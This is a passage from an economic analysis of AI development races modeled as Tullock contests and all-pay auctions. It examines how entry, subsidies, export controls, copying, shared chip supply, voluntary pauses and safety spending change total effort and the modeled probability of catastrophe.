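A slowdown by one developer affects a rival in two ways here. The rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But if its chance of winning is below one half, another month of head start now raises that chance by more than before, which gives it a reason to speed up. Gan finds that, starting from N equal developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, and by speeding up if it is less. The boundary is 3 for three developers,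 8 for four and 15 for five. With more developers, each has a smaller chance of winning, so the prize must be larger for the fear of losing it to outweigh the incentive to speed up.

In the baseline, three equal developers compete for a prize exactly three times the stake. Under Gan's formula, a developer facing a prize of this size slows down in response to a rival's slowdown if its own chance of winning is above one third. Each developer starts at one third, so rivals do not respond to a very small slowdown. A larger slowdown by one developer raises the other two above one third, so they slow down too. If the prize is very small relative to the stake, this threshold approaches one half, as in the basic Tullock contest.

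Even with this help from rivals, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. In the calibrated example, one developer's cut to a research share of 0.06 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57 per cent, while a common rule at the same share lowers it to 6 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an illustration, not an estimate. Whether rivals would slow down or speed up is less certain than the size of the gap, because with a somewhat smaller prize they would speed up after a small slowdown.

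*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop permanently. How a firm responds to its rival's stop depends on how quickly it learns of it. When the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from further progress, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the level of technology at which a firm racing alone would stop. If news of a stop arrives very slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. A Tullock contest cannot represent this difference, because all developers in it choose their effort at the same time.

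### Changes that affect every developer

If all developers value the prize equally, a larger prize raises their efforts in the same proportion. In the race with efforts of 48, 16 and 16, raising the prize V from 100 to 120 increases the efforts to 57.6, 19.2 and 19.2. Each developer's share of total effort stays the same because it depends only on how its unit cost compares with the others'.

The shares also stay the same if every developer's unit cost falls by the same percentage. If better chips halve the cost of effort for everyone, total effort doubles but total spending doesn't change. A larger prize raises both effort and spending. The race can therefore speed up while budgets stay steady.

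A subsidy of the same amount per unit, by contrast, favors the leader because it cuts the leader's cost by a larger percentage than the laggards' costs. Suppose developers with unit costs of 0.5, 1 and 1 each receive 0.3 per unit. Total effort rises from 80 to 125, of which the leader contributes 93.8. The other two each reduce their effort from 16 to 15.6, because the leader's expansion discourages them more than the subsidy encourages them.

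A greater chance that nobody wins lowers total effort when at least two developers remain active. With exactly two, raising R slightly from zero has almost no effect. Developers might think it more likely that nobody wins if they came to doubt that current methods could produce a highly capable system.

A dominant leader still increases its effort when R rises. With unit costs of 0.5, 1 and 1, raising R from 0 to 22.5 creates a 25 per cent chance that nobody wins. The leader's effort rises slightly, from 48 to 49.5, but each laggard cuts its effort from 16 to 9, so total effort falls from 80 to 67.5. Jensen compares R to the house in a gambling game, which can win but makes no choices.

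Jensen also describes a patent race model by the economist Glenn Loury in which R is the interest rate. A higher interest rate gives developers in that model two reasons to slow down, because R is higher and effort costs more.

### Subsidies, export controls and voluntary pauses

A subsidy for each additional unit of effort, such as cheaper electricity for training, is a positive shock to the developers that receive it and raises total effort. A fixed grant has no effect in the basic contest because it does not change what the next unit of effort costs or earns. In practice, it could still matter if it let a developer stay in the race or build a data centre it could not otherwise finance. Developers in the contest choose only one kind of effort, so we cannot use the model to judge whether a subsidy for safety research makes a race safer.

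An export control that makes advanced chips more expensive for one developer is a negative shock to that developer. If the unit cost of one of three equal developers rises from 1 to 1.4, its effort falls from 22.2 to 10.4, its rivals each raise their effort to 24.2, and total effort falls from 66.7 to 58.8. Once its unit cost reaches 2, the developer drops out and total effort is 50, so stricter controls would have no further effect. If the control instead limits how many chips the developer can obtain, it works like a fixed cut in effort, and the offset formula applies if the cut is small.

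But an export control may change more than one developer's costs. Suppose chips that manufacturers can no longer sell abroad become cheaper at home, and the two unrestricted developers' unit costs each fall from 1 to 0.8. The three unit costs still add up to 3, as they did before the control, so total effort returns to 66.7. The control doesn't slow the race overall, but it changes who leads, because the restricted developer's effort drops to 4.4 while each of the others' is 31.1. The restricted developer's government might also respond by valuing the prize more highly, and a 40 per cent increase in that value would cancel a 40 per cent increase in unit cost. Which case is closest to reality depends on the chip market and on governments' reactions, neither of which is part of the contest.

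A voluntary pause changes a developer's action without changing its payoff. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". In the basic contest, the pausing developer loses its chance of winning, but total effort falls. When one of ten equal developers pauses completely, its rivals make up 88 per cent of the lost effort, so the warning is nearly right about the pace of the race. It is much less accurate with three equal developers, where rivals make up 25 per cent. If newcomers can enter freely, they may replace all the lost effort.

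A joint pause avoids the offset but gives each participant a reason to break it. If three equal developers each agree to limit their effort to 15, total effort is 45 and each has a payoff of 18.3. A developer that secretly raised its effort to 24.8 would get 20.5. Gan likewise concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each developer would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh add in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that secrecy makes this worse, because a firm that can keep new capabilities internal for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

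The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed by the heads of six AI and chip companies in September 2026, commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. In the Tullock contest, this is correct if the audits cost each developer a fixed amount. If the audits instead raised every developer's unit cost by 10 per cent, total effort would fall by about 9 per cent.

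A developer or government considering a pause also needs to know how long the pause could last before a rival took the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this for two countries, one of which starts six months behind. How long the leader can halt without losing its lead depends partly on how quickly its knowledge spreads to the follower and, if computing power is growing, on when the halt begins. The basic contest has no dates and no initial lead, so its equilibrium would be the same for a pause of a week as for one of a year.

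## Which features of AI development preserve or reverse these signs?

In the basic Tullock contest, total effort rises when a developer enters or gains an advantage. Both effects stay positive if developers bid up the price of the chips they all need. But an advantage can lower total effort if a small lead nearly decides the contest, or if developers compete with different rivals. Entry can lower total effort if the highest effort always wins or if developers copy one another.

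### A small lead that nearly settles the race

Suppose again that competitive strength is x^r, where x is effort, and that cost is proportional to effort. If one of two developers puts in 10 per cent more effort than the other, its chance of winning is 52 per cent when r is 1 and 72 per cent when r is 10. The game is still aggregative, with total strength as the aggregate. But when r is above 1, the game fails the curvature condition and uniform local solvability no longer holds.

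With n equal developers, the condition for a best reply gives each an effort of

r·(n − 1)/n²·V/c

Each wins with probability 1/n, so its payoff is V/n − r·(n − 1)·V/n². A developer can always get zero by doing nothing, so this must not be negative, which requires

r ≤ n/(n − 1)

The limit on the exponent is 2 for two developers, 1.5 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten. Below the limit, entry still has the usual sign. With an exponent of 1.2, a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, total effort is 60 with two developers, 80 with three, 90 with four and 100 with six. Six developers just break even, so a seventh would stay out.

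The same reasoning sets a minimum chance of winning for any active developer, whatever its costs. A developer whose best reply gives it a chance s of winning spends r·s·(1 − s)·V, so its expected payoff is s·V·(1 − r·(1 − s)). This is negative if s is less than 1 − 1/r. When r is 1.45, no developer stays in the race with less than a 31 per cent chance. As rivals do more, a developer's chance falls to that level, and then it drops out all at once. Theorem 6, on which positive shocks raise the total, relies on backward replies that do not jump like this.

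With this exponent, three equal developers each make an effort of 32.2, for a total of 96.7, and each earns 1.1. If developer 1 cuts its unit cost by 5 per cent, no equilibrium has three active developers, because the other two cannot both keep a 31 per cent chance. If developer 3 leaves, developer 1 makes an effort of 38.1 and developer 2 makes 36.2, for a total of 74.3. No pure-strategy equilibrium has a higher total, so the cost cut reduces the largest total in such an equilibrium by almost a quarter.

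Above the limit n/(n − 1), equal developers have no equilibrium in which all make the same definite effort, but they may randomise their effort instead. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) proved that, when the exponent is above 2, two equal players have an equilibrium in which both randomise. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) worked out its form. If the exponent is 3 and the prize is 100, each player spends 60.1 with a probability of 79 per cent, 14.4 with a probability of 14 per cent, and otherwise one of a series of ever smaller amounts. Amounts between these do worse because they are too small to match a rival that spends 60.1 and larger than necessary against one that spends little.

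Each of these two players spends 50 on average, so their expected total already equals the prize. Entry cannot raise that total, because the developers' combined payoff would then be negative. Less is known about unequal developers. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) found almost no theory on whether equilibria exist when players differ and have increasing returns to effort.

The exponent for an AI race depends on how much luck there is in research. A small lead in effort will usually win if more computing power reliably produces a more capable system, but an unexpected discovery could put a smaller developer ahead. The exponent also depends on the prize, since several companies can share a market for AI services but only one can be the first to build a particular kind of system.

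### When the highest effort always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the developer with the highest effort always wins and the others cannot recover their effort. With three or more developers, this game is not aggregative in Acemoglu and Jensen's sense, because a developer's payoff depends on its strongest rival's effort, which total effort does not determine. Payoffs also jump when one developer overtakes another, so neither group of theorems applies.

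Suppose two developers have unit costs of 1 and value the prize at 10 and 9. Neither can settle on a definite effort, because its rival would either slightly exceed that effort or do nothing. In equilibrium, the first developer chooses an effort between 0 and 9, with every level equally likely. The second makes no effort one time in ten and otherwise randomises in the same way. If the first developer makes an effort of b, it wins with probability (1 + b)/10, so its expected payoff is 1 whatever level it chooses in this range, and it has no reason to prefer one to another. The average efforts are 4.5 and 4.05, for a total of 8.55.

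Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, give the general formula. If the two highest values are v₁ and v₂, with v₁ larger, expected total effort is

(v₁ + v₂)·v₂/(2v₁)

and everyone else does nothing. Now a third developer enters that values the prize at 30. The developer with a value of 9 gives up, and the one with a value of 10 makes no effort two times in three. The entrant's effort averages 5 and its remaining rival's averages 1.67, so expected total effort falls from 8.55 to 6.67. In a basic Tullock contest with the same values, the entrant would raise the total from 4.74 to 8.18, and all three developers would be active.

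This is the exclusion principle of Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*. They showed that a politician who wants to get as much as possible from lobbyists may do best by excluding those who value the political prize most. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proved that the principle does not apply to the basic Tullock contest.

Entry lowers the total in an all-pay auction only if the entrant is much stronger than the incumbents. In this example, an entrant that values the prize at 9 or less changes nothing, one with a value between 9 and about 14.1 raises the total, and one with a higher value lowers it. An advantage for the leader also slows this race by lowering the total, while an advantage for the laggard speeds it up. Two developers that both value the prize at 10 exert an expected total effort of 10. If one of them cuts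 its unit cost by two thirds, it behaves as if its value were 30, and the total falls to 6.67. If the laggard then improves until it behaves as if its value were 15, the total rises to 11.25.

A limit on effort, such as a cap on computing power, can also raise total effort instead of lowering it. If a government caps effort at 4.9 for the developers with values of 30 and 10, both go up to the cap, where each has an even chance of winning because the leader can no longer exceed the laggard's effort. Total effort rises from 6.67 to 9.8. Che and Gale discovered this effect in 1998, and Fang showed that it does not occur in a basic Tullock contest. There the same cap would hold the leader at 4.9, the laggard would raise its effort from 1.9 to 2.1, and the total would fall from 7.5 to 7. A cap below 3.3 would reduce total effort in either contest, since two developers at the cap would together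 make less than 6.67.

Gale and Stegeman show that the exclusion principle depends on the highest bid always winning. If the stronger bidder has to win by a set margin, it raises its bid by that margin and its rival bids as before. With values of 30 and 10, a margin of 15 raises expected total effort from 6.67 to 21.7. Nobody sets such a rule for AI developers, but a government creates a similar margin when it buys from a domestic developer unless a foreign one is clearly better.

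The reversal can also occur in contests that involve some luck. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found that many such contests have an equilibrium with the same average efforts as an all-pay auction. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which this is true of every equilibrium. But *A Nested Contest*, which combines the Tullock and all-pay rules, finds that total effort may lie outside the range between the two, so one cannot estimate the total for an intermediate case by averaging the extremes.

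People may also play differently from how the theory predicts. In the laboratory auctions of Fehr and Schmid's *Exclusion in the All-Pay Auction*, excluding the strongest bidder did not raise total bids even where the exclusion principle predicts it should. The strongest bidders chose a smaller but secure gain over a larger expected one. In the example above, the developer with a value of 30 could guarantee a win with an effort just over 10, which is more than the other two would make together without it. If the leader played this cautiously, excluding it would therefore lower total effort, contrary to the principle.

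### Copying

Developers learn from one another through publications and staff who change employers. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, or build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose that a fraction θ of each rival's effort adds to a developer's own. Its effective effort is then

x_i + θ·(X − x_i)

and its chance of winning is its share of all developers' effective effort. Only x_i and X appear, so the game is still aggregative. With n developers, the payoff is

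V/(1 + (n − 1)θ)·((1 − θ)·x_i/X + θ) − c·x_i

The term with θ alone is a chance of winning that a developer has even if it spends nothing. The rest is an ordinary Tullock contest for a smaller prize, so uniform local solvability holds for any given number of developers. If one developer's costs fall, total effort still rises.

Entry works differently because each additional copier shrinks the part of the prize that developers can win through effort. The results below use a prize of 100, a unit cost of 1 and a θ of 0.2.

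| Developers | Chance of winning without effort, each | Prize that effort can win | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 57.1 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 50 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 11.1% | 44.4 | 35.6 |

Total effort rises when the third developer enters and falls with each one after that. In general, another entrant raises the total only if θ is less than 1/(n(n − 1)), where n is the number of incumbents. The threshold is 0.5 for two incumbents, 0.17 for three and 0.08 for four. With nine incumbents, copying 1.4 per cent of rivals' effort is enough to make entry lower the total, because a newcomer would add little even without copying.

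This does not contradict Theorem 7. Acemoglu and Jensen compare entry with a game in which the newcomer is present but inactive, which in an ordinary contest is the same as being absent. Here, an idle copier facing three incumbents wins one time in eight, and its presence alone lowers their total effort from 38.1 to 33.3. When the copier starts to make an effort, the total rises, as the theorem implies, but only to 37.5, which is still less than before the copier appeared.

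A follower may copy the leaders while the leaders copy neither it nor one another. In the basic contest, a newcomer with a unit cost of 1.5 made no effort and left the three incumbents' total at 66.7. If it can copy 20 per cent of their effort, it still makes none of its own, but total effort falls to 55.6. The follower's expected payoff is 16.7, while each incumbent's is only 9.3. Betto and Thomas (2021), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, similarly find that players with higher costs and lower values than their opponent sometimes get larger payoffs in two-player contests where effort changes the value of the prize to the winner.

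Measures against copying therefore speed up the race in this model. If three developers block distillation and guard their methods well enough to cut θ from 0.2 to 0.1, their total effort rises from 38.1 to 50. People who want a slower race may disagree about such measures with people who want to protect trade secrets or keep capable models from those who would misuse them.

How much this matters for frontier developers depends on what they are competing for. A follower can distil only a system it can query, so it gets the results of a rival's effort after a delay. If the prize goes to the first developer to reach some capability, copying last year's model helps little, and θ is small. If the prize is the profit from selling AI services, a cheap model that is almost as good can take much of it, and θ is larger. Open-weight releases raise θ for every follower. Total effort is only one measure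 of progress. When the fourth developer enters, the sum of effective efforts rises from 53.3 to 60 because more developers benefit from the same work, but each developer's effective effort falls from 17.8 to 15.

### A shared supply of chips

An earlier example assumed that entry raises every developer's unit cost by a fixed percentage. Now let the price of a unit of effort depend on how much all developers buy, according to

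0.5 + 0.01X

The price depends only on total effort, so the game is aggregative. Uniform local solvability also holds, because the derivative that has to be negative is −V/X² − 0.01. This derivative would be negative for any price that rises with total effort.

Entry therefore raises total effort, though by less than at a constant price. With a prize of 100 and three developers that take their own effect on the price into account, total effort is 54.4 and a unit of effort costs 1.04. With a fourth such developer, total effort rises by 10 per cent to 60, the price rises to 1.10, and total spending rises by 16 per cent.

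A rising price also makes efforts more like strategic substitutes, because a rival's purchases make a developer's own more expensive. In the basic contest, a developer responds to more effort from rivals by increasing its own if it accounts for over half of the total. With a rising price and a total effort of 60, it does so only if its share is over 68 per cent. If total effort is 100 or more, every developer cuts back in response, whatever its share.

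If the supply of chips is completely fixed, entry raises their price but leaves total effort unchanged. Suppose there are enough chips for 50 units of effort and developers take the price as given. Three developers bid the price up to 1.33 and four bid it up to 1.50, but total effort is 50 in both cases. If one of three developers pauses and stops buying chips, the price falls to 1 and the other two buy everything it gave up, offsetting 100 per cent of its cut. The pausing developer can reduce total effort only by keeping its chips and leaving them idle, in which case the total falls to 33.3.

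A limit that applies to each developer separately has the opposite effect. Suppose three developers would each like to make an effort of 22.2 but have only enough electricity for 15. If one pauses, the others cannot expand, so total effort falls from 45 to 30 and the offset is zero. If a fourth developer enters with its own power supply of the same size, the incumbents stay at 15 and total effort rises to 60. The effect of a pause therefore depends on whether developers are short of something they could buy from each other.

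Chips are closer to a common pool than power connections are, since a manufacturer can sell the chips one developer doesn't buy to another customer. A power connection belongs to a particular site, although a developer can sometimes rent computing power at a rival's or a cloud company's site. Both limits loosen with time, because companies can build chip factories and power plants over several years but not within a few months. Even in the short run, the supply available for the race is not completely fixed, because developers can move chips from serving customers to research if the prize seems worth it.

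### When developers have different rivals

A common total can give some developers' efforts more weight than others', but the game is no longer aggregative if developers use different weights. This happens, for example, when a state project responds to foreign developers and a start-up responds to others in its own market.

*Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) studies games in which each player responds to its own weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. It derives a formula for how the equilibrium changes after a small shock. The formula requires a condition called strong monotonicity, which holds if each player's marginal payoff depends strongly enough on its own action compared with its neighbours'. This condition also guarantees a unique equilibrium.

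The formula implies that a shock that raises every player's marginal payoff by the same amount cannot lower the sum of their actions, but it doesn't imply this for a shock to one player. In the earlier example of a leader and two followers, which satisfies strong monotonicity, a shock that directly raises each developer's effort by 1 raises the total by 1.6, while the same shock to the leader alone lowers it by 0.4.

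That example used steeper responses than any in a basic Tullock contest, but uneven rivalry can reverse the sign without them. Suppose a general-purpose developer competes in four markets, each with a prize of 100, and faces a different specialist in each. Its effort improves a single model that it uses in all four markets. Every market is a basic Tullock contest, and everyone's unit cost is 1. In equilibrium, the general-purpose developer's effort is 64 and each specialist's is 16, for a total of 128. If the general-purpose developer's unit cost falls to 0.8, it raises its effort to 69.4, but each specialist cuts its own to 13.9, so total effort falls to 125.

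Each specialist offsets only part of the general developer's extra effort, but four specialists respond to it and, like the two followers in the earlier example, ignore one another. With only two markets, the general developer's advantage would raise the total.

The sign also returns to normal if the general developer runs a separate project for each market. Each market is then an independent contest between two developers, so the theorems apply to each one. The fall in unit cost raises total effort across the four markets from 200 to 222. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric* (2026) examines when two unequal rivals in several simultaneous battles have an equilibrium in which neither randomizes its effort. *Interconnected Contests* (2025) allows effort in one contest to spill over into others. This is probably closer to AI development, where a better coding model may also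 help with medical research, but not as much as a model trained for that research.

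## Does more total effort mean more danger?

The results so far show whether total effort rises or falls, but people usually want a slower AI race to avoid a disaster. If developers choose only their effort, and each unit of it adds to a danger they all share, then a change that speeds up the race also makes it more dangerous. But developers also choose how much to spend on safety, so danger does not have to rise and fall with speed. Published models of AI races differ on whether adding another developer makes a disaster more likely.

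### A shared hazard in the running example

Suppose that each unit of total effort, whoever makes it, costs every developer an expected loss of d. Developer i's payoff is then

V·x_i/X − c·x_i − d·X

The game is still aggregative. One more unit of a developer's own effort now costs it c + d instead of c, so the earlier solution holds with c + d as the unit cost. With n equal developers, total effort is

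X = (n − 1)·V/(n·(c + d))

Let the prize be 100, the unit cost 1 and d 0.25. Three developers then make a total effort of 53.3, a fifth less than the 66.7 they would make without the hazard. A fourth developer raises the total by 12.5 per cent to 60, the same percentage increase as without the hazard, and each incumbent's expected loss from a disaster rises from 13.3 to 15.

The hazard has such a modest effect because each developer counts only its own loss. With three developers, a unit of effort causes a total loss of 0.75, but the developer making the effort counts only its own share of 0.25. If a liability rule made each developer also pay for the losses it causes the other two, total effort would fall to 38.1.

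With four developers, each has a payoff of −5, but none would gain by stopping. A developer that stopped would save its spending on effort but lose its chance of the prize, and it would still face the danger from its rivals' 45 units of effort, so its payoff would fall to −11.25. In general, identical developers each have a negative payoff when n(n − 2) is greater than c/d.

The loss may also grow faster than total effort. If the loss is 0.005X², entry by a fourth developer raises total effort from 45.7 to 50, an increase of 9 per cent, and makes the race both faster and more dangerous. Uniform local solvability requires a certain derivative to be negative, and that derivative is −V/X² for any loss that depends only on total effort. Theorem 7 therefore still applies if the loss is smooth and rises at a constant or increasing rate.

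A large enough d nearly stops the contest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that a large shared catastrophe will restrain developers. It models the race as a series of investment decisions under uncertainty and finds a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion for two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, pacing, in which the leader waits for safety to catch up, is also an equilibrium, and at high levels it is the only one. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing in this model.

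### Speed and safety as separate choices

Now let developers in the running example buy safety as well as effort, at a cost of 1 per unit. Without any safety spending, each unit of total effort costs every developer an expected loss of 1. Each unit of safety spending, whoever pays for it, removes a little under a fifth of the loss that remains. If Y is total safety spending, the expected loss to each developer is

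X·e^(−0.2Y)

A developer buys safety until a little more would cost more than it saves. At the margin, a unit of safety saves 20 per cent of the remaining loss, so developers stop buying when the loss falls to 5. They stop at the same loss however hard they race, as long as the loss without safety spending would be above 5. When a fourth developer joins, total effort rises from 61.7 to 70, and total safety spending rises from 12.6 to 13.2, which is just enough to keep the expected loss at 5.

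Suppose instead that each developer's safety spending protects only against failures of its own system. Each developer then spends until its own system would cause it a loss of only 5, so each developer's total loss is 5 times the number of developers.

| Safety spending protects against failures of | Total effort, 3 developers | Total effort, 4 developers | Expected loss to each, 3 developers | Expected loss to each, 4 developers |
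|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer's system | 61.7 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the spender's own system | 51.7 | 55 | 15 | 20 |

If safety spending protects against every system's failures, entry speeds up the race by 14 per cent and leaves danger unchanged. If it protects only against failures of the spender's own system, entry speeds up the race by only 6 per cent but makes it a third more dangerous. Total effort alone is therefore a misleading measure of how much danger entry adds.

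A payoff in these games depends on two totals. One is total effort, and the other is total safety spending if safety is shared, or the total hazard from all systems if each developer's safety work applies only to its own system. Theorems about a single aggregate therefore do not apply directly, and we cannot infer from a rise in one total which way the other moves. AI developers do both kinds of safety work. A published method for detecting deception in models helps everyone, while a developer's tests of its own model before release mainly reduce the danger from that model.

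### A fixed budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), each dividing a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending more on safety reduces the risk of doom but delays AGI.

Their result on fragmentation holds the industry's total resources fixed and varies how many firms share them. With more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so total speed rises. What they call conditional doom risk, presumably the risk of doom given that somebody builds AGI, also rises. In the earlier example with a fixed supply of chips, entry could not raise total effort. But if developers can also use those chips for safety, entry can make the race faster and more dangerous even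 with the same number of chips.

A much simpler race than theirs shows how this might work. Let n developers share 100 units of compute equally, and let the probability of a disaster equal the fraction of all compute that goes to speed. The winner gets 100 if there is no disaster, and everyone loses 100 if there is one. If developer i puts x_i units into speed and the total is X, its payoff is

100·(x_i/X)·(1 − X/100) − X = 100·x_i/X − x_i − X

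This is the shared-hazard contest again, with c and d both equal to 1, except that developers give up safety rather than money for each unit of effort. Two developers put a total of 25 units into speed, three put in 33.3 and four put in 37.5. The probability of a disaster rises from 25 to 33.3 and then 37.5 per cent.

Each developer's payoff is 12.5 with two developers and −11.1 with three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose. In an account of the work from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

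In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional doom risk changes sign at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, which suggests that they reduce the risk below the critical size and increase it above that size. In the simple race, doubling everyone's compute doubles the compute they devote to speed but leaves the probability of a disaster unchanged, because developers divide their compute in the same proportions.

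This result complicates the case for restricting compute. A restriction delays AGI however many firms there are, but in a concentrated industry it could leave firms with too little to devote to safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

According to UChicago Harris, if one firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. Speed would then be a strategic complement. In the simple race with three or more equal developers, however, speed is a strategic substitute, so rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

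The direction of this response determines whether a developer would want to commit to a slower pace. In equilibrium, the developer has already chosen its best level of effort given its rivals' efforts, so a small cut barely hurts it directly. If rivals respond by speeding up, the developer loses because its chance of winning falls further and their effort adds to the danger. If they slow down, it gains in both respects. In that case, a commitment can leave all the firms better off, as UChicago Harris reports, but only if rivals believe it.

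The same reasoning may explain why a cautious public entrant is sometimes beneficial in the model. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. In the basic shared-hazard contest, by contrast, an active public entrant would always raise both total effort and danger.

### A race with calibrated probabilities

Gan puts numbers on a race with a shared hazard. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developer i's payoff is

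e^(−H)·e^(−r·T_i)·(V·p_i + B)

Here e^(−H) is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe during takeoff, where H is the total hazard accumulated from all developers. Developer i completes takeoff in month T_i, has probability p_i of winning the prize V, and keeps the stake B even if it loses. The monthly discount rate is r. Moving faster brings the payoff forward and raises p_i but, in the baseline, also increases H.

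The model does not assume that slower development is safer. Part of the danger builds up each month that a system of a given capability is in use, and the rest comes with each increase in capability. A slower developer spends longer at each level but has learned more about safety by the time it gets there. If safety knowledge did not grow, going slowly would only add months of exposure, and in that case even developers acting together would not slow down in Gan's calibration.

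Gan calls the reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, developers accept the delay if the value of a month is at least r. Their chances of winning do not change, so discounting is the only cost. A developer that chooses for itself counts only one nth of the hazard its own speed adds. Without a contest for the prize, it would accept the delay only if the value of a month were at least n·r. With the contest, the value must be at least

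n·r + κ·(n − 1)·π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. In the baseline with three developers, the required value is 0.25 per cent a month under the common rule, 0.75 per cent without the contest and 8.3 per cent with it.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
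|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, four developers already use all their compute for research except the 5 per cent reserved for safety, so adding a fifth developer cannot make them go faster.

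These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. It may be more natural to suppose that each new developer adds its own hazard. Under Gan's formula for that case, the required value of a month falls from 8.3 to 8.0 per cent when a fourth developer joins, which gives each developer slightly less reason to hurry. But in Gan's calculations, which go up to five developers, the probability of a catastrophe still rises with each one added, so the race can become more dangerous even as individual developers slow down.

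Removing the contest lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. But developers also race because they ignore the harm to others, and the contest's share of the reduction is smaller if we correct this first. If each developer counted the whole hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the probability would be 33 per cent. Then removing the contest would lower it to 6 per cent, and this drop is 39 per cent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 per cent. When Gan recalibrates the model so that racing carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, the shares are 69 and 20 per cent, with an average of 44 per cent.

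Few of the inputs are measurements. The 18-month takeoff and the number of developers come from the same AI Futures Project example as the 75 per cent probability, and Gan assumes that the prize's share is one half. The research share of 50 per cent is also an assumption, and Gan chooses κ so that racing developers arrive at it. The contest therefore accounts for any of that speed not explained by discounting and indifference to others' losses. Halving κ would cut the research share to 8 per cent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent. If the assumed probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits, because developers would go faster than assumed even without a contest.

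Better safety research makes this race safer, but developers respond by going faster. If each month of safety research produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe at the old speed would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing developers would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability would fall only to 66 per cent. Across Gan's cases with more productive safety research, this speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. Developers also speed up if each must use 25 per cent of its compute for safety. They put the rest into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also governed speed.

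Sharing capability findings has a much larger effect in this model. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would move the whole industry closer to danger. Gan finds that developers would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, open releases are delayed, and developers keep some of their research private. The model also doesn't account for foreign rivals, who can use what developers publish.

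### Can more developers make a race safer?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion on entry from Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the chance of winning follows a Tullock formula with an exponent α. If any developer's restrictions are looser than an unknown threshold, a catastrophe occurs and every developer loses 1.

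A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the rival alone determines the danger. In any equilibrium without randomisation, all developers therefore choose the same level of recklessness. The lowest possible level depends on the developer that values the prize most, since it has the most to gain from being more reckless. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, but Polborn concentrates on the least dangerous equilibrium.

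Two developers are the worst case if the prize is worth no more to anyone than avoiding the catastrophe. With more developers, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but a developer wiped out in a catastrophe directly loses just as much. Each developer also has a smaller expected prize to protect, which encourages recklessness, but this effect is weaker.

If the prize is worth 0.1, α is 3 and the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to recklessness, Polborn's full equilibrium condition puts the lowest possible probability of catastrophe at 6.7 per cent with two developers, 6.1 with three, 5.3 with four and 3.4 with ten. His shorter formula gives 2.6 per cent for ten, but it accounts only for small changes in recklessness, and a developer at that level of recklessness would gain by nearly doubling it. The probability still falls as developers join, but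 by less than the shorter formula implies.

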